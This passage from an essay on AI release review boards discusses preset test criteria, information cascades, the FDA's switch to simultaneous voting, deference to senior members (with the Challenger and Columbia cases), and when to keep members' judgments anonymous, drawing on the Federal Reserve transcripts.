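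Some scientific journals use a strict version of this, called a registered report, in which the journal reviews a study's methods and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Even if every hypothesis had been true, some studies would have failed to detect the effect, so 96% is implausibly high.

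The gap does not measure the effect of pre-registration alone. Researchers chose the format themselves and may have used it for riskier ideas. Ordinary journals also reject many negative results, whereas a registered report is published whatever the result. Scheel and her co-authors consider it plausible that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both explain part of the gap. Both problems have counterparts in a safety review, where staff can leave a disappointing test out of the file or try several analyses until one looks reassuring. The most useful feature to copy is therefore the early review. Before testing, board members would approve the test plan and state what they would conclude from each possible result.

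OpenAI already does part of this by setting threshold scores in advance for its automated tests. A score above one of these "indicative thresholds" means that a model may need stronger safeguards, not that OpenAI should hold it back. The framework describes the SAG dismissing a threshold only when a model's automated scores stayed below the preset score, but its list of options is not exhaustive. A firmer rule would require a deeper investigation after any score above the preset one. OpenAI also identifies a way to measure how well each safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold" for it. The framework does not specify whether staff must set this threshold before testing, or what happens if a safeguard misses it.

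GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate could be seen as either progress or a warning. Reviewers would have known how to interpret it if they had agreed beforehand that anything under 95% required another safeguard, or that 90% was enough.

A useful criterion should specify the pass mark, the version of the model, who will attack it, how many attempts they get, and how often staff may repeat the test. The number of attempts matters because a safeguard that fails 14% of the time would still survive 20 independent attempts about once in 20 tests (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 attempts without a success. Repeats matter because a bad safeguard can pass by luck. One with a 30% chance of passing each time has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

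The board should also decide in advance how to respond to intermediate results. For example, it could agree to release the model if no attack succeeds, fix the gap and run one new test if a single attack succeeds, and hold the model if more than one does. Members can still disagree about these rules, but they do so before they know whose position the results will support.

### Do written judgments make people stubborn?

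People may defend an estimate simply because they wrote it down. The best-known evidence for this objection comes from the same line-matching experiment by Deutsch and Gerard. Some students recorded their own answer before seeing the others', and the table shows how often they then gave the group's wrong answer.

| What students did with their first answer | Average errors made by following the group |
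|---|---|
| Wrote nothing down | 5.92 |
| Wrote it on an erasable pad and wiped it off each time | 3.90 |
| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away | 1.37 |
| Wrote it on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |

Writing down their judgments first made students far more resistant to the group. This improved their answers only because the experimenters had the group give wrong answers. If the group had been right, the same resistance would have kept mistaken students from correcting themselves.

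The risk is real, but it may be smaller for a board. The students judged lines they could see or had just seen, and most of them would have got the answers right on their own. Estimates of a model's risk are much less certain, and even in that experiment, students followed the group more when they had to judge the lines from memory. In the Zurich experiment, where the questions were hard, students typed in a first estimate and still moved a long way towards the others' estimates. On a board, giving in too easily may be the more common problem.

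The form can also make it easier for members to change their minds. A member who wrote that a week of failed attacks would lower their estimate to 8% is being consistent when they lower it after those attacks fail. Giving a probability also helps, because moving from 20% to 12% is less awkward than switching from "hold" to "release". No experiment described here tested these features, so a company should check how often members revise their estimates and whether they do so in response to new facts.

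Signing the form made no difference in the anonymous version of the experiment. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets still felt others could see what they had written. Students who wrote on the erasable pad were less committed to their first judgments, but a board that erased its members' first judgments would lose the record it needs. Members may also soften a judgment if they expect others to see it. In the Zurich experiment, first estimates seemed to be closer together when students knew the group would receive them, possibly because they did not want to look like outliers.

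### Thresholds that go out of date

The objection to fixed criteria is that AI changes too quickly for them. Anthropic gave this as one reason for dropping its predefined tests in 2024. OpenAI's framework shows how fast categories can change. In the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, and split "model autonomy" into several parts. It also said there that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It was still working on that update when it designated Astra Critical in September 2026.

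Test results also go out of date. Users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A reasonable pass mark may become too lenient within months.

These are good arguments against setting a score years ahead, but a board needs to set criteria only for the model under review, a few weeks before the results arrive. It can set new ones for the next model. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year, which may not be often enough for individual scores but suits the broader definitions of harm.

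Some standards should stay the same for longer. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021, and the model's effect on AI research to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. Updating these baselines every year would keep them current but hide gradual change. If each model were compared only with the last and allowed to be slightly more dangerous, a company could pass ten reviews in a row and end up with a far more dangerous product.

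The board should be able to change a criterion that turns out to be wrong. If staff find a flaw in a test before they have results, they can correct the criterion and record the date and reason. If they find it afterwards, the board should report the outcome under both the old and new criteria and explain why it prefers the new one. Over several releases, this record would show whether some corrections made release harder or nearly all made it easier.

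## Speaking order, voting order and deference to senior members

After members submit their private forms, the board still has to meet and reach a view. If members speak one at a time, the first few can determine what the rest say. Some later speakers sincerely learn from earlier ones and others keep quiet because an earlier speaker is their boss, but an observer can't tell which is happening.

### How a cascade forms

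An information cascade can form even when no one is timid or careless. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains that copying the people ahead can be a person's best choice, whatever their own information suggests.

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to be safe or unsafe to release. Each of seven board members has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. They vote aloud in turn, hearing the earlier votes but not the reasons for them. A member who finds the overall evidence evenly balanced votes according to their own private evidence.

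1. The first member votes according to their own evidence.
2. The second member can infer the first member's evidence from that vote. If the second member's evidence agrees, they vote the same way. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out, and they follow their own.
3. Suppose the first two both voted to release. If the third member's evidence points towards holding the model, they now have two pieces of evidence for release and one against, so they vote to release.
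4. The fourth member knows that the third would have voted to release either way, so the third vote tells them nothing. They are in the same position as the third member and do the same, as does everyone after them.

The first two members are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their votes cancel out, and the next two members start again. If enough members vote in turn, the board will therefore settle on the wrong answer with probability (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one in five. If members with balanced evidence tossed a coin to decide their vote, the probability would be two in seven.

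The table shows how often the majority is wrong when members vote in turn and when they all vote at once.

| Members | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 7 | 21.2% | 17.3% |
| 15 | 20.0% | 8.8% |

For a board of seven, the damage is smaller than the theory's reputation might suggest. The bigger loss is in how much the recipient can learn from the vote. If seven members vote in turn, they all agree whenever the first two do, so the board will be unanimous 56% of the time and wrong in one in five of those cases. If they vote at once, the board will be unanimous only 6% of the time, but wrong in fewer than 1% of those cases. An executive who receives a 7–0 recommendation should therefore ask whether the members voted in turn or at once.

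A cascade is also easy to overturn, because it rests on the evidence of very few people. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why mass behaviour can be fragile. In the example, six members may have voted to release the model based on only two pieces of evidence. A new public test result as informative as one member's evidence would be enough to make a doubtful seventh member vote to hold.

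Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory in a laboratory. Each participant saw a private draw from one of two urns, heard the earlier guesses, and then guessed aloud which urn it came from. Participants earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most cases where the early guesses were lopsided.

As in the Zurich experiment, participants heard no reasons. On a board, a cascade is a danger mainly when discussion has failed to bring out what members know. Field evidence is needed to determine whether ordinary discussion prevents cascades.

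### The FDA's change of voting rule

The closest field evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to advise on drugs and medical devices that are hard to judge. The committees' work resembles a release review. Members read a file beforehand, spend a day on presentations and discussion, and then vote on questions such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA makes the final decision.

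Until mid-2007, committee members voted aloud one after another, often giving reasons as they went. Since then they have voted simultaneously, first by raising hands and later by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes afterwards. In its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the agency cited the risk that early votes would create "momentum". It also worried that comments made during a vote could change what the question meant. The votes are still public, and officials read out each member's name and vote soon after voting ends.

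Transcripts from before the change show that members were aware of the voting order. When the chair called on Dr Katona to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In 2003 a member of another committee thought that everyone's answer should be no, but voted yes, with a condition, "to go along with what I have heard here so far". In 2001 the last person to vote on an arthritis drug remarked that the count was already 5 to 2, so his vote would not change the result.

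Three pairs of researchers have studied the change. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, closely read the transcripts of a small number of votes. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, built a statistical model of how members vote. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, analysed the discussions and tracked what happened to the drugs afterwards.

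| Study | Questions put to a vote | Unanimous, voting in turn | Unanimous, voting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 121, from 2005 to 2009 | 45% | 36% |
| Newham and Midjord | 813, from 1996 to 2014 | 48% | 29% |
| Chan and Markou | 1,091, from 1999 to 2016 | 45% | 26% |

The three samples overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. When Chan and Markou adjusted for differences in the products, the questions and the committees' membership, they found a smaller fall of 12 percentage points, from 45% to 32%.

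Fewer unanimous votes would not be an improvement if members had only become more erratic. In Urfalino and Costa's sample, votes with a majority of at least 75% but short of unanimity rose from 24% to 35% after the reform, so the total share of lopsided votes, including unanimous ones, hardly changed and the committees still mostly agreed. One or two people who would previously have joined the majority seem to have voted against it instead. The sample has only 38 votes from before the reform, so this pattern could be chance, but an advisory board would want this result because leadership would learn that someone disagreed.

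### Did members copy, or did they talk less?

Experts may agree because the evidence is clear or because they copy earlier votes, so counting agreements does not measure copying. Newham and Midjord separated these two causes with a model in which each member has private evidence, a personal standard of proof, and some chance of taking earlier votes into account. They used simultaneous votes, where members cannot copy each other, to estimate how far members agree on the evidence alone. They then used the exact sequence of spoken votes to estimate how much voting in order increased agreement.

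One study estimated that about half of committee members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of spoken votes changed as a result, or roughly one vote per question on a typical committee of 11. The share was this low because a member's own view usually matched the earlier votes.

Temporary members were more open to copying than regular ones (55% against 38%). The FDA often brings in temporary members for their knowledge of a particular disease or product, so some of the people invited for their expertise may have been the most willing to set it aside. The model also suggests that regular members had better information on average, which would make some of this copying sensible.

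In the model, voting in turn did the most damage when members' evidence was imprecise or when they treated every earlier vote as an independent opinion. Both conditions are likely on a release board, because its evidence about future misuse is weak and a member who hears four colleagues say "release" may not consider how many of them were following the first.

Newham and Midjord's model leaves out the hours of discussion before each vote, and Chan and Markou think most of the change happened there. They used software that places words with similar meanings close together to measure how widely the words spoken at each of 563 meetings were spread, and found that the spread increased after 2007. Members also shared speaking time more equally, and the share of questions addressed to fellow members rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Broader discussion accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity,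 and the remaining effect of the voting rule was too small to distinguish from zero.

Board members who expect to hear everyone's vote before casting their own may put less effort into the discussion. If they have to vote without hearing the others' votes, they need to find out beforehand what their colleagues know. The chair should therefore announce the voting method at the start of the meeting.

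The range of words used is only a rough measure of information, because a rambling discussion would also score well. Public attention to drug safety could also have changed both the discussions and the votes. It is therefore uncertain how much copying and discussion each contributed, but a board does not need to settle this, because both explanations favour simultaneous voting.

### Were the decisions better?

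Chan and Markou also checked what happened to 215 new drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. The makers or the FDA later withdrew 8.6% of the drugs from before the change, and 3.4% of those from after it, over safety or effectiveness. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

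Chan overstates the benefit of simultaneous voting in *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, from Emory University's Goizueta Business School, by describing the decisions it produces as "more than twice as effective". The withdrawal rates come from 6 drugs out of 70 and 5 out of 145, and the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for how long each drug had been on sale. The fall in new boxed warnings was still significant after that adjustment.

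There was also no comparison group, because the FDA changed every committee's rule on the same day. Around that time, the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest limits, and Congress was preparing a new law on the agency's powers after the scandal over Vioxx, a drug its maker withdrew in 2004. Any of these could have made the committees more careful. The results also don't include needless holds, because a drug the FDA rejects rarely reaches patients.

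The study is still better evidence than most boards have for any of their practices. It covers real experts making consequential judgments, and the remedy takes almost no effort.

### "Yes, but"

Spoken votes can also produce a misleading count because members can attach conditions to them. In February 2005 a joint FDA committee voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx back on the market. Urfalino and Costa found that four of the 17 had attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Those members had answered a different question from the one the FDA asked. Without their votes, the count was 13 in favour and 15 against.

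A release board would often face this problem, because "release with conditions" is one of its main options. Five members could each support release under different conditions. The chair would then hear a majority for release, even though no single set of conditions had majority support.

The FDA's remedy is to settle the wording before the vote, forbid discussion during it, and let members add qualifications afterwards. A release board could list each set of conditions as a separate option. Members who still could not choose would have to abstain. After the FDA's reform, abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1%, and some of the members who abstained would probably have said "yes, but" under the old rule. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2015), a later version of their work, argues that people have underestimated the effect of abolishing spoken votes.

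### Silence in front of powerful people

Urfalino and Costa distinguish influence, which changes what a person prefers, from power, which works through promises and threats, including unspoken ones. Copying is a form of influence because the member who copies has changed their mind. A member who keeps quiet in front of a powerful colleague is responding to power, because they still disagree but expect to be penalised for showing it.

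A board can often tell these apart by collecting a second private estimate after the meeting. Suppose the outside adviser in the invented case, who first wrote 20%, votes to release the model without comment. If the adviser's second estimate is 6%, and no new fact came up, the adviser probably copied others. If it is still 20%, the adviser may have kept quiet out of fear, or may think the benefits justify a 20% risk. The person who collects the forms should ask the adviser which reason applies.

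*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three studies in which leaders who felt more powerful talked more, and their teams communicated less and performed worse. This happened only when the person who felt powerful was formally the leader, because the other members then had to accept being talked over. The teams were temporary, and their leaders had little influence over anyone's career. A chair who also decides on promotions could have a larger effect, though the studies did not test this.

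The best-known real cases come from two space shuttle disasters. The evening before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching because they feared the cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA managers on the conference call objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, where one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

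The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position and recommended the launch, contrary to its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know the engineers had originally recommended against it.

The engineers argued their case and stopped objecting only after they lost. An invitation to disagree is unlikely to draw many objections once the most powerful people in the conversation have announced their answer.

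In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but their requests did not go through the proper channels, and shuttle managers ended the effort to get them. One engineer wrote an email calling this decision wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it to the managers. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that year, members of the assessment team said they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they pressed the point. The board also criticised managers for expecting the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA's usual standard was to prove it was safe.

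These inquiries are detailed, but they are weak evidence of how often silence causes harm, because investigators study launches that went wrong and nobody has counted how often managers overruled a warning and no accident followed. The *Challenger* launch also had causes other than power. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that repeated flights with damaged seals had made the damage seem normal to both engineers and managers. If she is right, a more outspoken group might still have approved the launch.

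### Why a company's own board is exposed

The FDA's advisers had relatively little to fear from disagreeing, because they had careers outside the agency and no one on the committee managed another member. By contrast, members of a release board usually work for the company whose product they are judging, and often for the people who will receive their advice.

Appointment is one source of pressure on board members. At OpenAI, for example, SAG members who want another term depend on leadership. But even if every member says exactly what they think, a board will become more agreeable over the years if leaders tend to reappoint people they find easy to work with.

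Reporting lines matter more from day to day. A member may object to a launch twice a year but needs the goodwill of a manager and the product teams every week. A chair who is also a member's manager has a say in that member's pay. Someone who slows a launch that would have been harmless may get a reputation for obstruction, since no later event will show that the delay was justified.

Owning shares can make employees more cautious, since a disaster might destroy the shares' value. But an unnecessary launch delay can cost them money within weeks, while the harm from a dangerous release may come much later and fall mostly on outsiders. A board member with valuable shares may also hesitate to antagonize the company that controls when they can sell.

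In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never done so, and it dropped the terms. These applied to departing staff rather than review board members, but they show how a company could use equity to discourage criticism.

Outside members have fewer of these ties, though an adviser who wants the company to renew a contract still has something to lose. No one knows how much such ties keep members of AI companies' boards from speaking up. Chan and Markou suggest that disagreeing may be harder in permanent organisations than on an FDA committee, which would make good voting rules more valuable there, but that closed meetings with little outside scrutiny may make it easier. Their data cannot show which effect is larger.

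### Voting at once

Boyer-Kassem and Imbert point out in *Group Decision Making with Balanced Procedures* that public or semi-public voting is still routine in governments, juries and company boards. A release board that votes aloud could adopt the FDA's method at its next meeting. The chair would read out the options, answer questions about their meaning and stop the discussion. Everyone would then vote at the same time and explain their votes after the result was displayed.

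Buttons or written votes work better than raised hands, because people can look at how others are voting before raising their own. On a video call, members can type their votes and send them when the chair signals.

Simultaneous voting keeps board members from copying each other's votes, but it does much less to protect them from pressure from the chair, because they know the chair will see their votes a few seconds later. Reducing their fear of the chair's reaction may require hiding who cast each vote. The FDA rejected this for its own committees because it wants to attach each opinion to a named expert.

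Simultaneous voting also doesn't prevent some members from dominating the discussion beforehand. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Seating determined speaking order, and members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. Early speakers may have framed the question and won over undecided colleagues before the later speakers had their turn. The analysis covered only non-unanimous votes, so it left out any case where the whole panel conformed.

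### Junior members first, the chair last

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, requires judges in capital cases to give their opinions starting with the most junior. The aim is to let juniors speak before they know what their seniors think.

The junior-first rule does not reduce cascades among equally informed members, since somebody always has to go first. In the example with seven voters, reversing the order would leave the error rate at 21%. If junior members know less, the rule could start a cascade from weaker evidence. It does reduce the pressure to defer to senior members, because junior members speak before there is a senior view to contradict. But speaking first is uncomfortable, as Dr Katona's reply suggests, and a nervous analyst may guess what the chair wants to hear.

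A board that has already collected private forms can do better by starting with the people whose evidence or estimates differ most from the others'. In the invented case, the biosecurity specialist would speak first and describe the late test result. The product lead, who gave the lowest estimate, could speak next so that the board heard both sides early. The chair would still speak last, but rank would not otherwise affect the order.

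The case for having the chair speak last is stronger, and the rule has few drawbacks. Chairs can run a meeting without giving their own opinion, by asking questions and making sure that everyone contributes. They need to ask about both sides, since a chair who questions only the case for delay has revealed a preference. The rule also fails if members have already seen the chair's estimate, so the person who collects the forms should send out the others together but hold back the chair's until everyone else has spoken.

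### Keeping the chief executive out of the discussion

A chief executive's presence can affect a meeting even if they say nothing, because members may watch for signs of approval. The chief executive can avoid this by staying away until the board has voted. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings so that they would argue more freely. The crisis ended well, but many other things contributed, so this is only suggestive evidence that his absence helped.

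Keeping the chief executive out of the discussion would be easy at a company where the board advises and the chief executive decides afterwards, as at OpenAI. Where the chief executive is one of two people who approve a release, as at Anthropic, the specialists could still hold their discussion without either of them. In both cases, someone has to make sure that those who were absent still hear any objections. The *Challenger* launch went ahead partly because top officials had not heard the engineers' objection. The chief executive should get the members' own written reasons as well as the chair's summary, then meet the board to ask questions.

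Staying away from the meeting won't help much if everyone already knows what the chief executive wants. An executive who has announced a launch date, or who sends a trusted deputy, has much the same influence as one who attends.

### When deference is correct

Senior people often know more, and a board that ignored this would waste information. An alignment lead who has reviewed ten models may sense that a test result is wrong before being able to explain why. It is hard to decide how much weight to give that judgment.

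Suppose one of the seven members is right 90% of the time, the other six are each right two-thirds of the time, and everyone's errors are independent.

| How the board reaches its answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Everyone follows the best member | 90.0% |
| Seven equal votes, cast at once | 87.8% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 91.9% |

Suppose a board has seven members who judge independently, one right 90% of the time and the other six each right two-thirds of the time. Following the most accurate member then gives the right answer more often than an equal vote. If that member were right only 80% of the time, an equal vote would do better, at 85.6%. The two methods do equally well when that member is right about 87% of the time. If votes are weighted optimally for accuracy, the vote of a member who is right 90% of the time counts slightly more than three colleagues' votes combined,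 so the others should overrule that member only if at least five of the six disagree.

Real colleagues share errors, which lowers the accuracy the best member needs for deference to outperform a vote. This strengthens the case for deference only if the board knows who its best member is. Serious failures are too rare to show that a chair is right 90% of the time. Practice forecasts that could reveal shared errors would also show whether senior members are more accurate.

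Rank is a poor substitute for that record. People reach senior positions for many reasons, including commercial success and skill at managing others, and their expertise rarely covers every risk. A security lead's view deserves extra weight when the board discusses an attack on the filters, but may not when it discusses a biological risk. In the invented case, members should defer to the specialist on the late test result, even though the chair is more senior.

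Even a real expert's opinion is most useful when it is independent and comes with reasons. If the alignment lead says that the previous model produced the same alarming score because of a faulty test, staff can check this. Members need to defer only on what the expert cannot explain. Deference is also worth less if the expert has merely adopted the chief executive's view, because members would then be deferring to someone who had not examined the evidence.

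Members can also defer to a senior colleague's decision without changing their own view of the facts. A member may accept that the chief executive has the authority to release a model and still leave their estimate of 20% on the form. Thiokol's engineers had no authority to stop the launch of *Challenger*, but the NASA officials who could stop it needed to know what the engineers believed.

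## What should be anonymous, and to whom

Even when everyone votes at once, members who fear the chair's reaction may want to hide their votes from the chair. The directors, however, may have good reason to know who thought what.

A review produces four things that people can sign or leave unsigned: private first judgments, comments in the discussion, final votes, and reports that someone has broken the rules. A company can hide the author of each from any combination of colleagues, the chair, the chief executive, the directors and the public. For example, it can show the directors who wrote a first judgment but withhold the name from the other board members.

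### What anonymity gains and what it costs

Anonymity mainly helps by making members less afraid of the people who control their pay or place on the review board. These people usually include the chief executive and may include the chair. Members usually risk less by being candid with directors, because directors seldom deal with individual staff. Publicity carries other risks, such as hostile press coverage or a lawsuit.

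Anonymity also reduces deference. If the chair's estimate of 3% is one of seven unsigned numbers, members have to judge it by the reasons attached. The Delphi method, which collects repeated anonymous estimates, relies on this. But hiding people from one another doesn't eliminate social pressure. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students judging the lengths of lines from behind partitions still followed a wrong majority, though somewhat less often than they did face to face.

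Anonymity makes it harder for readers to judge how much weight to give an estimate. In the earlier example with one unusually accurate member, weighting votes by accuracy beat equal votes by about four percentage points. Hiding names gives up that advantage, but only if the board knows how accurate its members are. Members may also read the file less carefully if nobody will ask them about their answers. Without a record of who wrote what, the company can't learn whose estimates tend to be good.

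These drawbacks are smallest for reports of rule-breaking. If someone reports that staff skipped a test, an investigator can check the logs without knowing who reported it, but nobody can check an estimate of 20% that way.

### Which kinds of accountability improve judgment

How much a board loses by hiding names depends on whether people judge better when they have to answer for their judgments. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that they do so only under particular conditions. People think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and how people reached their judgments than about the conclusion.

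People who know what their audience wants can agree with it. If they learn about the audience only after committing to a position, they tend to defend that position. If they know beforehand that they will have an audience but not what it wants, they have to anticipate objections. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability nearly always influences decisions, "but it's not always good".

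Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, apply this research to intelligence analysts, who also make uncertain judgments for powerful readers. In some experiments, accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their view. In others, they stuck with failing plans, got distracted by barely relevant details, or became more averse to risk and ambiguity. That aversion could lead a board to hold releases needlessly, because the evidence in a release review is nearly always ambiguous.

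Much of this research took place in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* tested working staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It reports that accountability sometimes led them to stress information the people they answered to would find acceptable, even if it wasn't the most accurate.

The chief executive is therefore a poor audience for a member's first judgment, because staff usually know whether the chief executive wants to launch. Directors are a better audience if they have not signalled a preference and understand the evidence well enough to ask good questions. Members should know before they open the review file that directors will read their reasons with their names attached.

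The directors would also have to choose whether to judge members on their reasoning or on results. Tetlock and Mellers call these process and outcome accountability. Outcome accountability can be unfair to a careful analyst, and people who expect blame may stay close to the consensus because their employer can't fire all of them. Outcome accountability also encourages gaming. At H. J. Heinz, division managers who earned bonuses only when profits rose from the year before shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth.

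Judging people on process can turn into paperwork that impresses superiors without improving anyone's thinking. Judging results lets a dissenter who turns out to be right get credit for it, which matters a great deal on a safety review board. The biosecurity specialist who wrote 30% could show a dated, signed form. Since serious failures are rare, directors should judge members mainly on their reasons and keep scores only for the practice forecasts, where outcomes arrive soon enough for the scores to be meaningful.

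### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence of how a record changes a discussion among experts comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Seven governors and twelve regional bank presidents take part in its discussions, and twelve of the nineteen vote at any one time.

Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts and later agreed to publish future ones too, with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

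Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modelled how committee members with careers to protect would behave in public and in private, then compared the model with what members of the Federal Reserve's FOMC had said in meetings. After the Federal Reserve decided in 1993 to publish the meeting transcripts, members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair.

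Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of transparency as well as harm. They used software that sorts words into topics to analyse 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006, and they examined two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented readings of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. In the second, Greenspan stated his preferred policy and the others responded. After 1993 the meetings became more scripted, with more numbers and less back-and-forth.

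The economy also changed over those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have less of a reputation and more reason to build one, so publicity should affect them more.

| Part of the meeting | How newer members changed relative to experienced ones |
|---|---|
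| The economy (prepared) | Used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics |
| Policy (mostly unprepared, after the chair had spoken) | Spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language |

Openness seems to have made newer members prepare more and also conform more. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics each member raised came up later in what other members said. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan, which suggests they brought more information. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit was at least as strong as the harm.

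That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A member can influence what others talk about without being right, and the study did not test whether the committee set interest rates better. The loss of back-and-forth could be especially harmful for a release board, because groups use questions to find facts that only one member knows.

Disagreement can also move out of the recorded meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chair used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Governors cast more than half of the committee's dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 but only 4 of 76 from 1994 to 2013. The transcripts may not be the main reason for the drop, but it shows that a vote with little dissent can hide disagreement that was settled outside the meeting. Private bargaining probably doesn't explain the effects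 that Hansen and colleagues found, because they were stronger among the regional presidents alone, who had fewer chances for such conversations.

AI companies' reviewers differ from central bankers in ways that could make conformity worse. A governor's full term is 14 years, while a member of OpenAI's SAG serves one year. Outsiders read FOMC transcripts five years after the meeting, but a review board member's manager could read the minutes the next morning. But deference at the Federal Reserve did not begin with the transcripts. Lawrence Roos, a former regional president, had remarked years earlier that a young president with a family to feed tended to oppose the governors more gently.

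Release boards should probably put members' names on the judgments they prepare alone, because accountability encourages preparation. Minutes of the open discussion should record the arguments but not who made them, so that members can try out half-formed ideas and drop them.

### Seven people who know one another

Removing names from forms does little to hide who wrote them in a group of seven. Each member recognises their own form, which leaves six forms to match to six people, with 720 possible matchings. If the member can identify three of those people from what they wrote, only six matchings remain.

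The content of a form often identifies its author even when the name is removed. In the invented case, only the biosecurity specialist had seen the late test result, so citing it identifies the specialist. The outside adviser's form mentions hearing the launch date from the product lead on Monday, and the product lead would remember that conversation. Lawyers and engineers also write differently, and colleagues who have exchanged emails for years will recognise a favourite phrase.

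Secret votes have a similar weakness and mainly protect people who kept quiet. A 7–0 result reveals everyone's vote, and after a 6–1 result, members will suspect that whoever argued for the losing side cast the dissenting vote.

The person who collects the forms can act as a neutral secretary and make authors harder to identify:

- Remove the date, the time and the line about views heard from colleagues from the copies that members see.
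- Separate the estimates from the reasons, so that recognising someone's argument does not reveal their number.
- Group similar reasons and rewrite them in one plain style, then ask each author to confirm that the meaning has survived.
- Send new facts to everyone as an addition to the review file, without saying which member supplied them.
- Collect forms from a few qualified staff outside the board, which enlarges the pool of possible authors and may also bring in new information.

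A language model could do the rewriting, though a board should not use the model under review. If members want to know how somebody arrived at a figure of 30%, the secretary can also pass the question to that person and return the answer without a name.

This makes it harder to start the discussion with whoever's estimate differs most, since calling on the specialist first would reveal who gave the 30% estimate. The secretary can ask the specialist beforehand whether they mind. If they do, the chair can open with the late test result and ask the whole board what it means. Anonymity still protects expert knowledge less well than opinions, because a specialist may have to speak when nobody else can explain the test.

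This arrangement gives the secretary power, and an executive who wants to know who objected may press the secretary for names. The company should bar anyone from asking, and the secretary should be able to report such requests to the directors. Authors should also be able to see the final wording of every reason, which makes it harder for the secretary to soften the ones that favour delay.

### Hidden in the room, named in the record

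A board doesn't have to choose between signing everything and signing nothing.

| Design | Who can match views to names | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed throughout | Everyone | Members can weigh expertise | The chair and chief executive see who objected |
| Unsigned in the room, signed in the directors' record | The secretary and the directors | Members can be candid and still answer for their reasons | A director may tell the chief executive |
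| Unsigned, with a sealed list of names | The secretary, until an agreed event such as a serious incident | Strong protection that still allows a later check | Directors can't weigh expertise when they need to |
| Secret ballot with no list | Nobody | Strongest protection against pressure | Nobody can learn from the record who judged well |

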